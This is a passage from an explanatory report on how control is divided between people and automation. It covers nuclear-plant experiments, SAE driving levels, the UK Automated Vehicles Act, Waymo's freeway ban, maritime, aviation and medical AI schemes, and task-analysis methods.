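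### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2020 experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning answered them in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and continued to warn designers that the prediction lacked support in complex work.

The experiment did not measure routine performance. I think this is the most damaging objection regarding the trade-off, and it would be hard to answer.

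The prediction is that automation improves performance in normal operation and worsens it in failures, so testing it requires measuring both. In their 2018 comparison, Jamieson and Skraaning classified the crews' results as routine performance, but the later article treated them as performance in a failure.

The experiment also had only eight crews, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning replied by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (a power of 0.94), and they again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This is a good answer, although it can't rule out smaller effects.

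The dispute over awareness is harder to settle. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed. Ratings collected after a scenario may also reflect what operators worked out by the end, too late to help them. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself included very indirect measures, such as counting an operator's errors as lost awareness. Their complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't make their own measure any better. The surprising rise in awareness is probably their least secure finding.

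Awareness might also rise because automation frees attention that people can give to the system, an explanation that supporters of the prediction can accept. But people can also give that attention to something else. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers' awareness got worse under automation if they turned to tasks other than driving. A control-room crew busy with a fault, however, has little reason to turn its attention away from the plant.

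Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' complaints about being out of the loop deserved more weight, because the questions were so close to the subject of the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the prediction concerns performance, and that people may dislike automation merely because it is new to them. Both points are reasonable. The complaints could be an early sign of problems that a study of eight crews was too small to reveal, but they don't show that anyone performed worse.

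### What counts as a failure of automation?

Wickens and colleagues' remaining objection was that the prediction is about failures of the support system itself, such as suggesting a wrong step. In this case, a valve in the plant stuck while the procedure system kept working. More help from a working system might well make a plant fault easier to manage.

This grew into a wider argument in 2024, when a journal published *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, by Skraaning and Jamieson, with 15 commentaries. They argued that researchers defined failure either too narrowly, as a fault in the automation alone, or so broadly that it covered almost any misunderstanding. They proposed three categories:

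- elementary failures, in which part of the automation breaks or loses power;
- systemic failures, in which the automation works as designed but receives bad data, conflicts with another system or meets conditions its designers did not plan for;
- breakdowns in interaction, for example when the automation enters a mode that its operator doesn't know about.

The crash of a Turkish Airlines jet near Amsterdam in 2009 shows why the second category matters. A faulty altimeter gave a false height, so the autothrottle cut the engines to idle during the approach. The autothrottle itself had not broken, but that distinction did not help the pilots. Van Paassen and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that operators regard any loss of automated support as a failure of the automation, whatever its cause.

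The stuck valve resembles a systemic failure, because the procedure system could not move to its next step until the valve had closed. One commentator who rejected the experiment on most other grounds agreed that many real failures are like this. The narrow definition also creates a problem for Wickens and colleagues, who cite aviation accident reports to support the prediction. If bad data from a sensor doesn't count as an automation failure, some of the best-known accidents don't count either.

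Another weakness of accident reports is that they cover the occasions when people failed to recover, and contain little information about how often crews with more or less automation recovered without an accident. They show that experienced operators can fall out of the loop, but not that the risk rises steadily with the degree of automation.

Some researchers have tested how operators respond when a procedure system makes mistakes. Slides published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe a system that sometimes omitted a green check mark when the plant had met a step's requirement, and sometimes showed one when the plant had not. Unlicensed operators at a training centre noticed the missing marks but not the false ones. In a follow-up at a plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as the plant's rules and training required. The slides also raise the possibility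 that so much checking could overload the shift supervisor. One follow-up is weak evidence, but it suggests that results from novices may not carry over to professionals trained to verify what the machine reports.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have added detail but have not resolved the dispute. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared approval and veto arrangements, similar to levels 5 and 6 on the 1978 scale, in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*. The participants were students new to the work.

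With the more automated arrangement, the students responded about a fifth faster to a second task, suggesting they had attention to spare. But they rated their workload during the procedure as higher and felt more pressed for time, and their heart rhythms also suggested more effort. Schreck and colleagues suggest that people may adopt different strategies at different levels. A student who has to catch a mistake before the machine acts may need to watch more intently than one who can take time to approve. If so, workload doesn't simply fall as automation rises, even for novices. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on drivers' workload as mixed.

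Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several degrees of automation for controlling a simulated steam generator in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*. A highly automated design and one in which the operator and the automation act by agreement did best overall. This fits the better-supported half of the prediction, which concerns routine work. A designer would still need to know how each design performs when the automation fails.

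Evidence on AI decision support is thinner. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) examines how an AI tool's mistakes affect people's willingness to rely on it. To test the lumberjack prediction, researchers would also have to vary how much of the decision the tool makes, from summarising the evidence to recommending an action to carrying it out, and then make the tool fail. No well-known experiment has done this with professionals.

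### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would use licensed operators in a realistic simulator and compare at least two designs, one that only analyses information and one that also chooses actions. The researchers would measure performance during a long period of normal running and again after a failure. Some crews would face a fault in the support system and others a false sensor reading, so that neither side could dismiss the results by objecting to the type of failure. Operators would also have other tasks that demanded their attention, and the researchers would check during the scenario, rather than afterwards, whether the operators knew the current state of the plant.

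A crew can be surprised by its first failure only once, so each crew can contribute only one result, whereas the Halden crews each worked under all four conditions. A standard two-sided test needs about 26 crews per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference between two groups (0.8 of a standard deviation). Two designs and two kinds of failure make four groups, or 104 crews. With three operators per crew, the study would need 312 licensed operators, which is presumably why nobody has done it. The incentive to do it may be growing, since *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes economic pressure to automate more of the work in advanced reactors.

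Both sides would have to agree beforehand on how large a loss of performance would matter in practice. If crews with the more automated design did better in normal operation and worse by at least that margin after a failure, the prediction would hold for professionals. If the results ruled out a loss that large, designers of such plants could stop treating the degree of automation as a warning sign in itself. If the loss appeared with only one of the two kinds of failure, designers would need to know how a system is likely to fail before they could use its degree of automation to judge the risk.

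## How do safety rules for cars, ships, aircraft and medicine divide control?

Regulators have had to divide responsibility between people and machines without waiting for researchers to agree on how well people perform at each level of automation. Their best-known tool is the set of driving levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016. SAE prepared the current edition, from April 2021, with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO and SAE list the joint version as due for revision, and DIN, the German standards body, says work on a replacement began in August 2023.

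SAE International's six levels look like a shorter version of the ten ranks of 1978. The main difference is that SAE first defined the driving tasks and then derived the levels from them.

### The tasks behind the driving levels

The "dynamic driving task" is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic:

- steering;
- controlling speed;
- watching the road and preparing to respond;
- carrying out the response;
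- planning manoeuvres, such as overtaking;
- making the car's presence and intentions clear with lights, horn and signals.

Choosing a destination and deciding when to travel are not part of it.

The scheme also defines a feature's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as daylight driving below 25 miles per hour on one military base. If the system fails or the car is about to leave those conditions, a person or the system must perform the fallback, which means either continuing to drive or bringing the car to a safe stop.

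| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches and responds? | Who handles the fallback? | Where does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
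| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

Each level is therefore shorthand for an assignment of tasks. A level applies to a feature while that feature is in use, so one car can have features at different levels. SAE International gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. The car is at Level 0 when all of these features are off.

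A level also has to be stated with its operating conditions. SAE International acknowledges that the division of roles and the operating conditions are separate dimensions, which it combined into one set of levels for simplicity. Because the level does not measure ability, a Level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology than a Level 4 airport shuttle on a closed track, a kind of system that has existed for decades.

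SAE International tries to stop people from reading the levels as a ranking by calling them "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they are names and not ranks. This is only partly convincing. Level 4 need not be better than Level 3, but each level gives the system everything it had at the level below and either adds something or removes a limit. SAE International itself describes a "step-wise progression". Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the scheme and its critics in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* and found that people still use the numbers as a ranking. Some suppliers advertise "L2+" systems, though J3016 rules out fractional levels.

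The manufacturer assigns a feature's SAE level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A Level 4 test car remains at Level 4 even while an engineer sits at the wheel ready to intervene. A Level 5 feature doesn't automatically lose its level when it meets a road it can't handle. This keeps everyone's intended role clear, but it means the level describes what the manufacturer intended and is weak evidence of what the car can do. The certificates that some researchers propose for AI agents would have the same weakness if developers awarded them to their own products.

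### Who takes over at Level 3?

The line between Levels 3 and 4 matters most to the person in the driver's seat. A commuter who turns on a Level 3 traffic-jam feature on a freeway no longer has to watch the road, but she has to be "receptive", meaning able to notice an alert and act on it. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without listening for it.

A few miles on, emergency workers are sending traffic off the freeway because of a crash. The system can't handle the diversion, so it alerts her to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. She takes the wheel and follows the diversion. With a Level 4 feature, she would have been a passenger and could have slept, because the system would have had to bring the car to a safe stop if she did nothing.

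If the user of a Level 3 car falls asleep, they are breaking the rules of their role, but SAE International's J3016 still classifies them as the person ready to take over. The car may have a function that stops it in its lane when the user fails to respond. Level 3 doesn't require this function because SAE treats it as outside the levels.

Inagaki and Sheridan criticised this gap in 2018, and Inagaki summarises their argument in slides at the University of Tsukuba. In the basic model, the system switches off "an appropriate time" after asking the driver to take over. They ask whether that is sensible when the driver has not reacted. The system makes the request when it calculates that a person should drive, but nothing guarantees that the person will. Level 3 can include both a car that switches off regardless and a car that stops first, although the two pose very different risks to a sleeping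 driver.

Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to get a feel for the process, and even a driver who is awake may similarly need more than a few seconds to take over. Driving is more familiar than running a chemical plant, and a driver can often see the problem as soon as she looks up. But some of the situations in which a system prompts the driver to take over are likely to be confusing. David Kaber, the defender of levels, proposed a different Level 3 in which the person does more of the navigation and monitoring, according to EE World Online. This would keep drivers better informed but remove most of what makes Level 3 attractive.

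### Supervision at Level 2

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road, supervises the system and takes over immediately when necessary. Fitts and Bainbridge warned against giving people this kind of job.

Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, turn the warning into a legal argument. They begin with the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018 while Autopilot was on. Tesla replied that the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga answer that a court may hold a designer liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer had not taken. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people are bad at monitoring machines for long periods, which Level 2 requires drivers to do. Such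 crashes were therefore foreseeable, and the drivers were not solely to blame.

This is an argument about what courts should conclude, not a ruling. A court would also have to identify a precaution that would have helped. One possible precaution is a system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. SAE International says such systems are mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3, but the levels don't require them. One Level 2 car can track the driver's eyes and slow down if she looks away for too long, while another does nothing, so a buyer can't tell from the level whether a car has this protection.

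Canellas and Haga go further and blame the levels themselves for encouraging manufacturers to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the driver. SAE International can reply that it only describes what manufacturers build, and that J3016 "imposes no requirements". Abolishing the term "Level 2" would not remove those cars from the road. But categories have effects once officials adopt them. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted the SAE levels, and Canellas and Haga note that in many states Level 2 was the highest level manufacturers could sell without formal regulation. They also cite Sheridan, who gave NHTSA's categories as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

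A more technical objection is that the tasks don't separate as neatly as the table suggests. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) points out that a Level 2 driver has to respond to hazards by steering or braking, which is supposedly the system's job. It also argues that people notice hazards partly because they are controlling the car. If so, designers can't assume that drivers will watch the road in the same way when the system is steering.

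### Emergency braking and other features at Level 0

J3016 covers only features that perform part of the driving task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so it doesn't count. The same goes for electronic stability control, blind-spot warnings and lane keeping assistance that nudges a drifting car back. Ordinary cruise control doesn't count either, because it holds a speed without responding to traffic. A car with only these features is at Level 0, "no driving automation".

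The levels describe jobs, so they exclude features such as emergency braking that leave the driver's job unchanged. But a buyer who compares two cars by level learns nothing about some of the features most directly aimed at preventing crashes.

The boundary is also hard to remember. Kim and colleagues list lane keeping assistance as a Level 1 feature and describe it as keeping the car centred. J3016 explicitly excludes lane keeping assistance from Level 1, but includes features that steer continuously to keep the car centred. Drivers are unlikely to know the difference if specialists use one name for both.

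### The case for a shared vocabulary

Before J3016, engineers, lawyers and journalists used words such as "autonomous", "self-driving" and "unmanned" to mean different things. Some people used "autonomous" only for cars that need no driver, while others applied it to any automation. To give these groups shared terms, SAE International largely adopted an existing German scheme, adding Level 5 and more precise definitions. The levels let manufacturers, insurers and legislators agree quickly on whether a driver has to watch the road.

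The levels have worked less well for the public. Kim and colleagues cite a survey, taken before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. The survey doesn't prove that the levels caused the mistake, since advertising and product names alone could have caused it.

Replacing SAE's terms has proved difficult. Seppelt and colleagues wrote new names and definitions for ordinary drivers, and asked 292 people which driving tasks they would have to perform with each type of automation. The best of the new terms scored significantly higher than SAE's for two of the six types, significantly lower for two, and about the same for the other two. People understood the lowest and highest levels of automation best under either scheme. The respondents were on average over 60 and were recruited through university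 websites, so other drivers might do better or worse, but the result gives little reason to think that friendlier names would be enough.

Seppelt and colleagues concluded that the public may need only two categories, "driving" and "riding". The legal website Newly Possible has a similar rule, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Koopman (2021), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes modes based on the user's responsibilities and recommends them alongside the SAE levels, which engineers would keep. Two categories would help most with Level 2, where people are tempted to think they are riding. Level 3 fits them badly because the person may stop watching but must stay available to take over.

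Manufacturers and officials already treat the levels as a first approximation. Kim and colleagues held a workshop with seven experts and reviewed owner's manuals for six Level 2 systems. The manuals described named features and did not use the levels. Officials used levels to explain automation to the public, but used specific features and requirements to draft rules. The sample is small, though airlines similarly dropped their level policies.

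### The UK's legal test for self-driving

SAE International describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", so a legislature that wants to assign responsibility has to write its own rules. The UK Parliament did this in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which uses a legal test instead of the SAE levels.

A vehicle passes the test if its maker or adapter intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and it can do so safely and legally. Travelling autonomously means that the vehicle's equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, which rules out Level 2. Officials judge the vehicle for particular locations and circumstances, so it could pass on motorways but fail in towns.

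A manufacturer assigns an SAE level based on its own design intentions, but the test in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State to be satisfied that the vehicle is capable of driving itself. Ministers must set out safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Each authorisation must specify how the feature is switched on and off, where and when it may operate, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

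A user-in-charge is someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because an authorised feature is engaged. The Act protects this person from prosecution for offences arising from the way the vehicle drives, so if it runs a red light, the user-in-charge has not committed the offence. The company behind the authorised feature answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives.

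For all other purposes the Act treats her as the driver, so she must still make sure, for example, that the vehicle is insured and roadworthy. The immunity also has exceptions. In particular, if the vehicle issues a formal demand that she take over, she becomes responsible for the driving again once the time allowed runs out, even if she hasn't touched the wheel.

This is clearer than J3016 about who is responsible after an unanswered request, but it doesn't make the handover easier. A driver who looks up from a film may understand her legal position and still misjudge the traffic.

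A person's legal role can also differ from their SAE role. For example, a feature might drive on motorways without needing human help but leave the rest of the journey to a person. Under J3016 this is Level 4, and the person in the driver's seat is a passenger while the feature is engaged. In the UK the feature would probably need a user-in-charge, because it can drive for only part of the trip, and the same person would keep many of a driver's duties. They could not work out which duties they keep from the SAE level alone.

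A licensed operator must oversee vehicles that need no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis. Using one with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offence. The driver of a Level 2 car remains fully liable, so Canellas and Haga's criticism of asking people to supervise applies as much in Britain as in America.

Most of this has yet to take effect. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until its safety principles are in force, and Carrilho's summary for the website Net Zero Compare, updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the target for full implementation. Internationally, governments approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, as reported in China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

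### Waymo and the highway patrol

A car can still drive unsafely when the division of tasks between car and occupant is clear. Waymo's driverless taxis are at Level 4, so their passengers have no part in the driving. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed the company's permit to keep the taxis off freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, reports that one had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

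The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard", the Associated Press reported (Kelety, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them. That month, Fortune reported Waymo's statement that there had been no injuries or collisions.

Police may slow or hold back freeway traffic by driving a patrol car slowly in front of it, for instance so that workers can remove debris from the road ahead. Considered only as an object, the patrol car is a slow vehicle with free road ahead of it, which drivers would normally overtake. Overtaking it is wrong because the officer has the authority to direct traffic and is using it.

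SAE's levels don't account for that authority. They divide the driving task between the user and the system, and treat police as part of the surroundings. J3016 mentions an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign, but only to explain that this doesn't make the officer a remote driver. The officer has created a condition for the system to sense. Responding to such conditions is part of the driving task, so a Level 4 system is responsible for responding correctly. The level doesn't indicate whether the car can recognise an instruction, how an officer can tell that the car has interpreted it correctly, or what the officer can do if it hasn't, whereas an officer can shout at a human driver who misunderstands.

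In one of SAE International's examples of remote assistance, a Level 4 car meets unannounced roadworks and contacts a person elsewhere, who sends it a new path. This works only if the car detects that it needs help. If it misidentifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to contact that person.

California ordered limits on where the cars could drive. The cars were at Level 4 before and after the order, and they continued to carry passengers on city streets. The regulator needed to know about driving conditions and the cars' behaviour, as UK ministers will when they authorise a vehicle for particular roads.

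The incident also doesn't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall, because a car can handle one kind of situation badly and still have a good average record. Fortune reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

### Ships, aircraft and medicine

Other fields have schemes that resemble the driving levels, but they classify different things and have different legal effects.

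| Scheme | What it classifies | What follows legally |
|---|---|---|
| SAE levels | A driving feature while in use | Nothing, unless a law adopts the levels |
| UK self-driving test | A vehicle with a particular feature, in stated places and circumstances | Whether the vehicle can be authorised, and so who answers for its driving |
| International Maritime Organization degrees | A ship at a given time | Nothing directly; governments used them to review existing treaties |
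| European Union Aviation Safety Agency levels | An AI system in a particular use | How much evidence the applicant is expected to provide |
| American Medical Association categories | A medical service | How doctors and insurers describe the service for billing |

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defined four degrees of autonomy for a review of its treaties completed in 2021. At the first degree, seafarers are on board and some operations are automated. At the second, people control the ship remotely, but seafarers on board can take over. At the third, people control the ship remotely and no seafarers are on board. At the fourth, the ship's operating system makes decisions and acts by itself.

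The IMO's scale mixes where the people are with who makes the decisions. A ship that a captain steers by hand from shore would be at the third degree, although a person is doing all the work. SAE International, by contrast, states that "remote driving is not driving automation". The IMO's choice made sense for its review because many maritime rules assume a crew on board, and that assumption fails whether a remote captain or a computer controls the ship. But the scale would be a poor guide to how much a ship's software can do. The IMO also recognised that a ship could move between degrees during one voyage.

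The IMO planned a code for autonomous ships, with a voluntary version in 2026 and a compulsory one taking effect in 2032. The code sets goals for functions such as navigation and firefighting. The groups preparing it agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who need not be on board but must be able to intervene when necessary. The master is responsible whatever the degree of autonomy, whereas in the UK an authorised driving feature relieves the person in the driving seat of part of the responsibility. The maritime approach makes clear who is accountable. But it could also make a master on shore answerable for a decision that software made too fast for anyone to stop, so it matters a great deal whether the master can actually intervene.

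In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has three main levels for AI systems, each with two parts. Its 2024 guidance builds on the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens:

- Level 1 AI assists a person, either by gathering and analysing information (1A) or by supporting a decision (1B);
- Level 2 AI works in a team with a person, and can decide and act under the person's direction (2A) or supervision (2B);
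- Level 3 AI decides and acts with a person as a safeguard at most (3A), or with no human supervision (3B).

EASA also considers how much authority the person keeps. The person has full authority up to Level 2A and partial authority at Level 2B, where the person and the system may share a goal and adjust who does what. An applicant uses the level to work out which of EASA's objectives apply, including how explainable the system must be and how its makers should design its interaction with the crew. The applicant has more to prove when the system has more authority. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications based on this guidance for Levels 1 and 2. The level does not determine who is to blame for an accident.

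The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes the codes that US doctors use to bill for their work. Since 2022, the codes have come with three categories for services that involve AI. In an assistive service, the machine detects something that may be relevant, such as a suspicious area on a scan, and a clinician interprets it. In an augmentative service, the machine also analyses or measures the data in a clinically meaningful way, but a clinician still has to interpret the result. In an autonomous service, the machine reaches a conclusion without a clinician's involvement at the time. For example, one code covers retinal imaging in which software at the clinic analyses the pictures and produces the report.

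The AMA then divides autonomous services into three levels that closely resemble the 1978 scale. At the first, the machine offers a diagnosis or treatment option, and nothing happens until a clinician acts on it. At the second, it starts the process but alerts the clinician, who can override it. At the third, it starts the process, which continues unless the clinician takes the initiative to contest it.

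The AMA classifies the service, so the same software can fall into different categories in different clinics. One hospital might use a program to mark areas for a radiologist, as the AI in a large Swedish breast-screening trial did among other tasks, while another might issue the program's reports directly. The second use would need its own evidence and, usually, its own permission from the US Food and Drug Administration, which separately decides what uses a manufacturer may sell a device for. Calling a service autonomous doesn't give the software that permission or release the clinic or the manufacturer from liability if a patient is harmed.

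## How can control be described by goals, workflows and tasks?

The American Medical Association starts from the service rather than the software. Task-based models go further by having an analyst work out what the job requires before deciding whether a person or a machine will do each part.

### Subtasks and decisions

The best-known method is hierarchical task analysis, which the British psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan developed in the 1960s. The analyst writes down the overall goal, divides it into subtasks, divides those again, and adds a plan that gives the order and conditions for doing them. For the operator of the undersea arm with an oil leak to deal with, the analysis might begin like this:

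- 0: Stop the leak. Plan: do 1 to 4 in order, and go back to 1 if oil is still escaping.
- 1: Find the leak.
- 2: Choose which valve to close.
- 3: Close it. Plan: move the arm to the valve (3.1), grip the handle (3.2), turn it (3.3).
- 4: Check that the oil has stopped.

The analyst could further divide "grip the handle" into finger movements. To decide when to stop, Annett and Duncan multiplied the probability of getting a step wrong by the severity of the consequences, and divided the step further only if the result was unacceptably high.

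The hierarchy doesn't show who does each step. The designer assigns the steps later and can compare several assignments. If the computer chooses the valve and the operator approves the choice, the designer has to add a step, "approve the valve", and work out what the operator must know to do it.

Goal-directed task analysis is a way to find this out. Mica Endsley developed it to establish what situation awareness consists of in a particular job. The analyst interviews experienced operators and lists their goals, the decisions each goal involves, and what they need to know for each decision, including the basic facts, what those facts mean together, and what is likely to happen next. To approve closing a valve, the operator needs the pressure along the pipe, an idea of which stretch is losing oil, and a forecast of what else will lose supply. If a screen with a thirty-second countdown leaves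 out the forecast, she can't use her veto sensibly, and a longer countdown won't help much.

### What the work permits

An analyst using either method has to think of the goals and steps in advance. Naikar and Elix (2016) argue in *Integrated System Design* that this is a serious weakness, because the greatest threats to complex systems come from events that nobody foresaw. They cite a study of an American fire department whose procedures forbid teams to attack a fire from opposite sides, since one team can push the fire onto the other. But a firefighter described an incident in which attacking from opposite sides was the main tactic. An analyst working from the rule book would have excluded this tactic, and one who watched only ordinary fires would probably have missed it.

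They prefer cognitive work analysis, a framework that Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues originated. It sets out the limits within which people or machines can do the work effectively, and leaves them to choose how to do it. It has five parts, illustrated below with examples for a maritime surveillance aircraft.

| Part | What the analyst establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain | Purposes, priorities, functions and physical resources | The crew has to find and identify vessels, and has sensors and windows to do it with |
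| Activity | What someone or something has to do and decide | Where to position the aircraft to identify a target |
| Strategies | The different ways of doing it | By radar or by eye |
| Work organisation | How the participants can share the work | Who can reach the radar controls |
| Worker competencies | What the work demands of human abilities | How much skill it takes to interpret the signals |

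The framework has good experimental support as a basis for designing displays. Naikar and Elix list controlled experiments, in fields from process control to neonatal intensive care, in which people performed better with displays derived from the framework than with existing ones. The evidence for using it to design teams is weaker, consisting of industrial case studies. Researchers judged these by whether the analysis influenced practice, produced something that conventional methods would not have, and fitted the project's schedule and budget. Meeting these criteria doesn't show that the resulting teams worked better.

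### Who could do each task

Naikar and Elix add a diagram of work organisation possibilities, which records everyone who could do each task. To draw it, the analyst lists what the work demands and checks each item against six criteria. For an aircraft that the Royal Australian Air Force was planning, these gave results such as:

- regulations: the captain has to be one of the flying crew, so only they can take on work that needs the captain's authority, such as arming weapons;
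- safety and reliability: at least two people have to share the piloting, although one could manage it;
- access to information and controls: only people at a window can sight targets by eye;
- coordination: it would be simplest for one person to run all the sensors;
- competencies: one person would take too long to learn them all;
- workload: running them all would also be too much work for one person.

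The analyst then keeps only the limits that hold in every situation. Coordination and workload seldom produce such limits, because a crew may accept a heavy load or awkward communication for a while in an emergency.

The number of possible arrangements grows quickly. Four stations on the aircraft have windows. If one person sits at each and at least one of them must look for targets, this task alone can be arranged in 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways. Naikar and Elix estimated roughly 10²⁷ arrangements for the whole aircraft. Designers have to design each station, and the training for it, for every task its occupant could take on, but they don't have to examine every arrangement. If an electrical fault then disables the sensors, the crew can send extra people to the windows even if no one planned for that fault.

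Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, says that levels of automation describe "who does what", whereas Naikar asks "who can do what". The FAA does something similar on a small scale when it records whether a pilot could manage the fuel. The diagram extends the idea to a whole crew and can include machines as well as people. Naikar, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, argue that most models assume one person working with one machine, whereas responding to a wildfire or a pandemic involves many distributed teams.

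This flexibility requires training people for tasks they may rarely do, and Bainbridge's point about fading skills applies to all of them. Naikar and Elix suggest easing the training burden, for example by letting a newcomer serve as a deputy while learning the full job. They acknowledge that they had demonstrated the approach only conceptually and had not fully established that it was viable.

### What makes an allocation sound

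The diagram shows which arrangements are possible and leaves open which to prefer. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, set out five requirements that any division of work should meet:

1. Each person or machine can perform each function it has.
2. Each can perform all its functions together, including at the busiest moments.
3. The division doesn't create more coordination than the team can manage.
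4. The division suits the way the work changes over time.
5. The designers chose it deliberately, and early enough to change it cheaply.

An arrangement can meet the first requirement and still be poor. Suppose a pilot steers with the control column while the autothrottle manages the engines. Both can do their jobs, but speed and pitch (the angle of the nose) affect each other, so when the autothrottle changes the speed, the pilot may have to correct the pitch. A table that assigned steering to the pilot and power to the autothrottle would not show this extra work. Feigh and Pritchett think many such problems appear only in detailed simulation or real operations.

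They also find a double standard in how designers apply the first requirement. Designers often consider a machine capable of a function if it works in expected conditions, but when they give the same function to a person, they also ask whether that person can be responsible for the result. If the machine does the work and a person remains responsible, that person also has to check the machine, and this task may not appear in the plan.

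The requirements come from a review of earlier research and reasoning from first principles. They help a designer reject a bad allocation, but Feigh and Pritchett deliberately did not propose a method for finding a good one. Roth, Sushereba and Militello (2019), in *Function Allocation Considerations in the Era of Human Autonomy Teaming*, come closer to one. They found that most documented projects had used a single method, and recommended combining methods for four activities:

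1. analysing what the work demands;
2. exploring different ways to distribute it among people and machines;
3. examining how the people and machines would depend on each other, in routine conditions and when something unexpected happens;
4. comparing the trade-offs between the options.

A designer who follows this sequence has several candidates to compare before settling on one.

### Use at nuclear plants

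In *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization*, Kovesdi (2023) of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, matched methods to Roth and colleagues' four activities.

Researchers can analyse the demands by interviewing staff about where the current work causes trouble and by mapping the plant's goals and functions. They can explore alternatives with a grid that marks who would perform each function in each situation. They can then easily see, for instance, that one operator would have six functions during a reactor shutdown and only one in normal running.

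Kovesdi proposes examining how people and automation depend on each other using decision ladders, which are diagrams of the information and judgements that lead to a decision. An alternative is System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe control actions, such as a command that comes too late. Researchers can then compare design options by having people try them in a simulator with touchscreen panels, while measuring performance, workload, situation awareness and teamwork.

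Some of this work has gone beyond proposals. For a major safety-related digital upgrade at a US plant, researchers used decision ladders to identify the key decisions that licensed operators would make during certain plant disturbances. They used these decisions to set performance standards for the manual actions that mattered most to safety and that the upgrade affected. Another team combined an analysis of goals and functions with System Theoretic Process Analysis to write requirements for software that supports preventive maintenance.

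These projects show that engineers can use the methods on real plants and get specific results. Kovesdi does not report a comparison with a plant that chose its automation by level, so it is still unknown whether the extra analysis produced a better division of work. The wider framework, in which plants would weigh technical, economic and safety risks together, was still a proposal in 2023.

### The Swedish mammography trial

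A large trial of AI in breast screening compared the results of two ways of dividing the same work. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which AI software helped determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

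*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in enough detail to list the tasks in the AI group.

| Task | Who does it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Score the scan for cancer risk, from 1 to 10 | AI | If it fails to produce a score, two radiologists read the scan |
| Route the scan | Software, following the researchers' rule | One reader for scores of 1 to 9, two for a score of 10 |
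| Read the scan | Radiologist | Sees the risk score from the start |
| Mark suspicious areas | AI | Only for scores of 8 to 10; the radiologist reads without the marks, then with them |
| Read the scan again | Second radiologist | Only for a score of 10 or no score; can see the first reader's assessment |
| Settle difficult cases | Two radiologists together | At a consensus meeting, if a reader asks for one |
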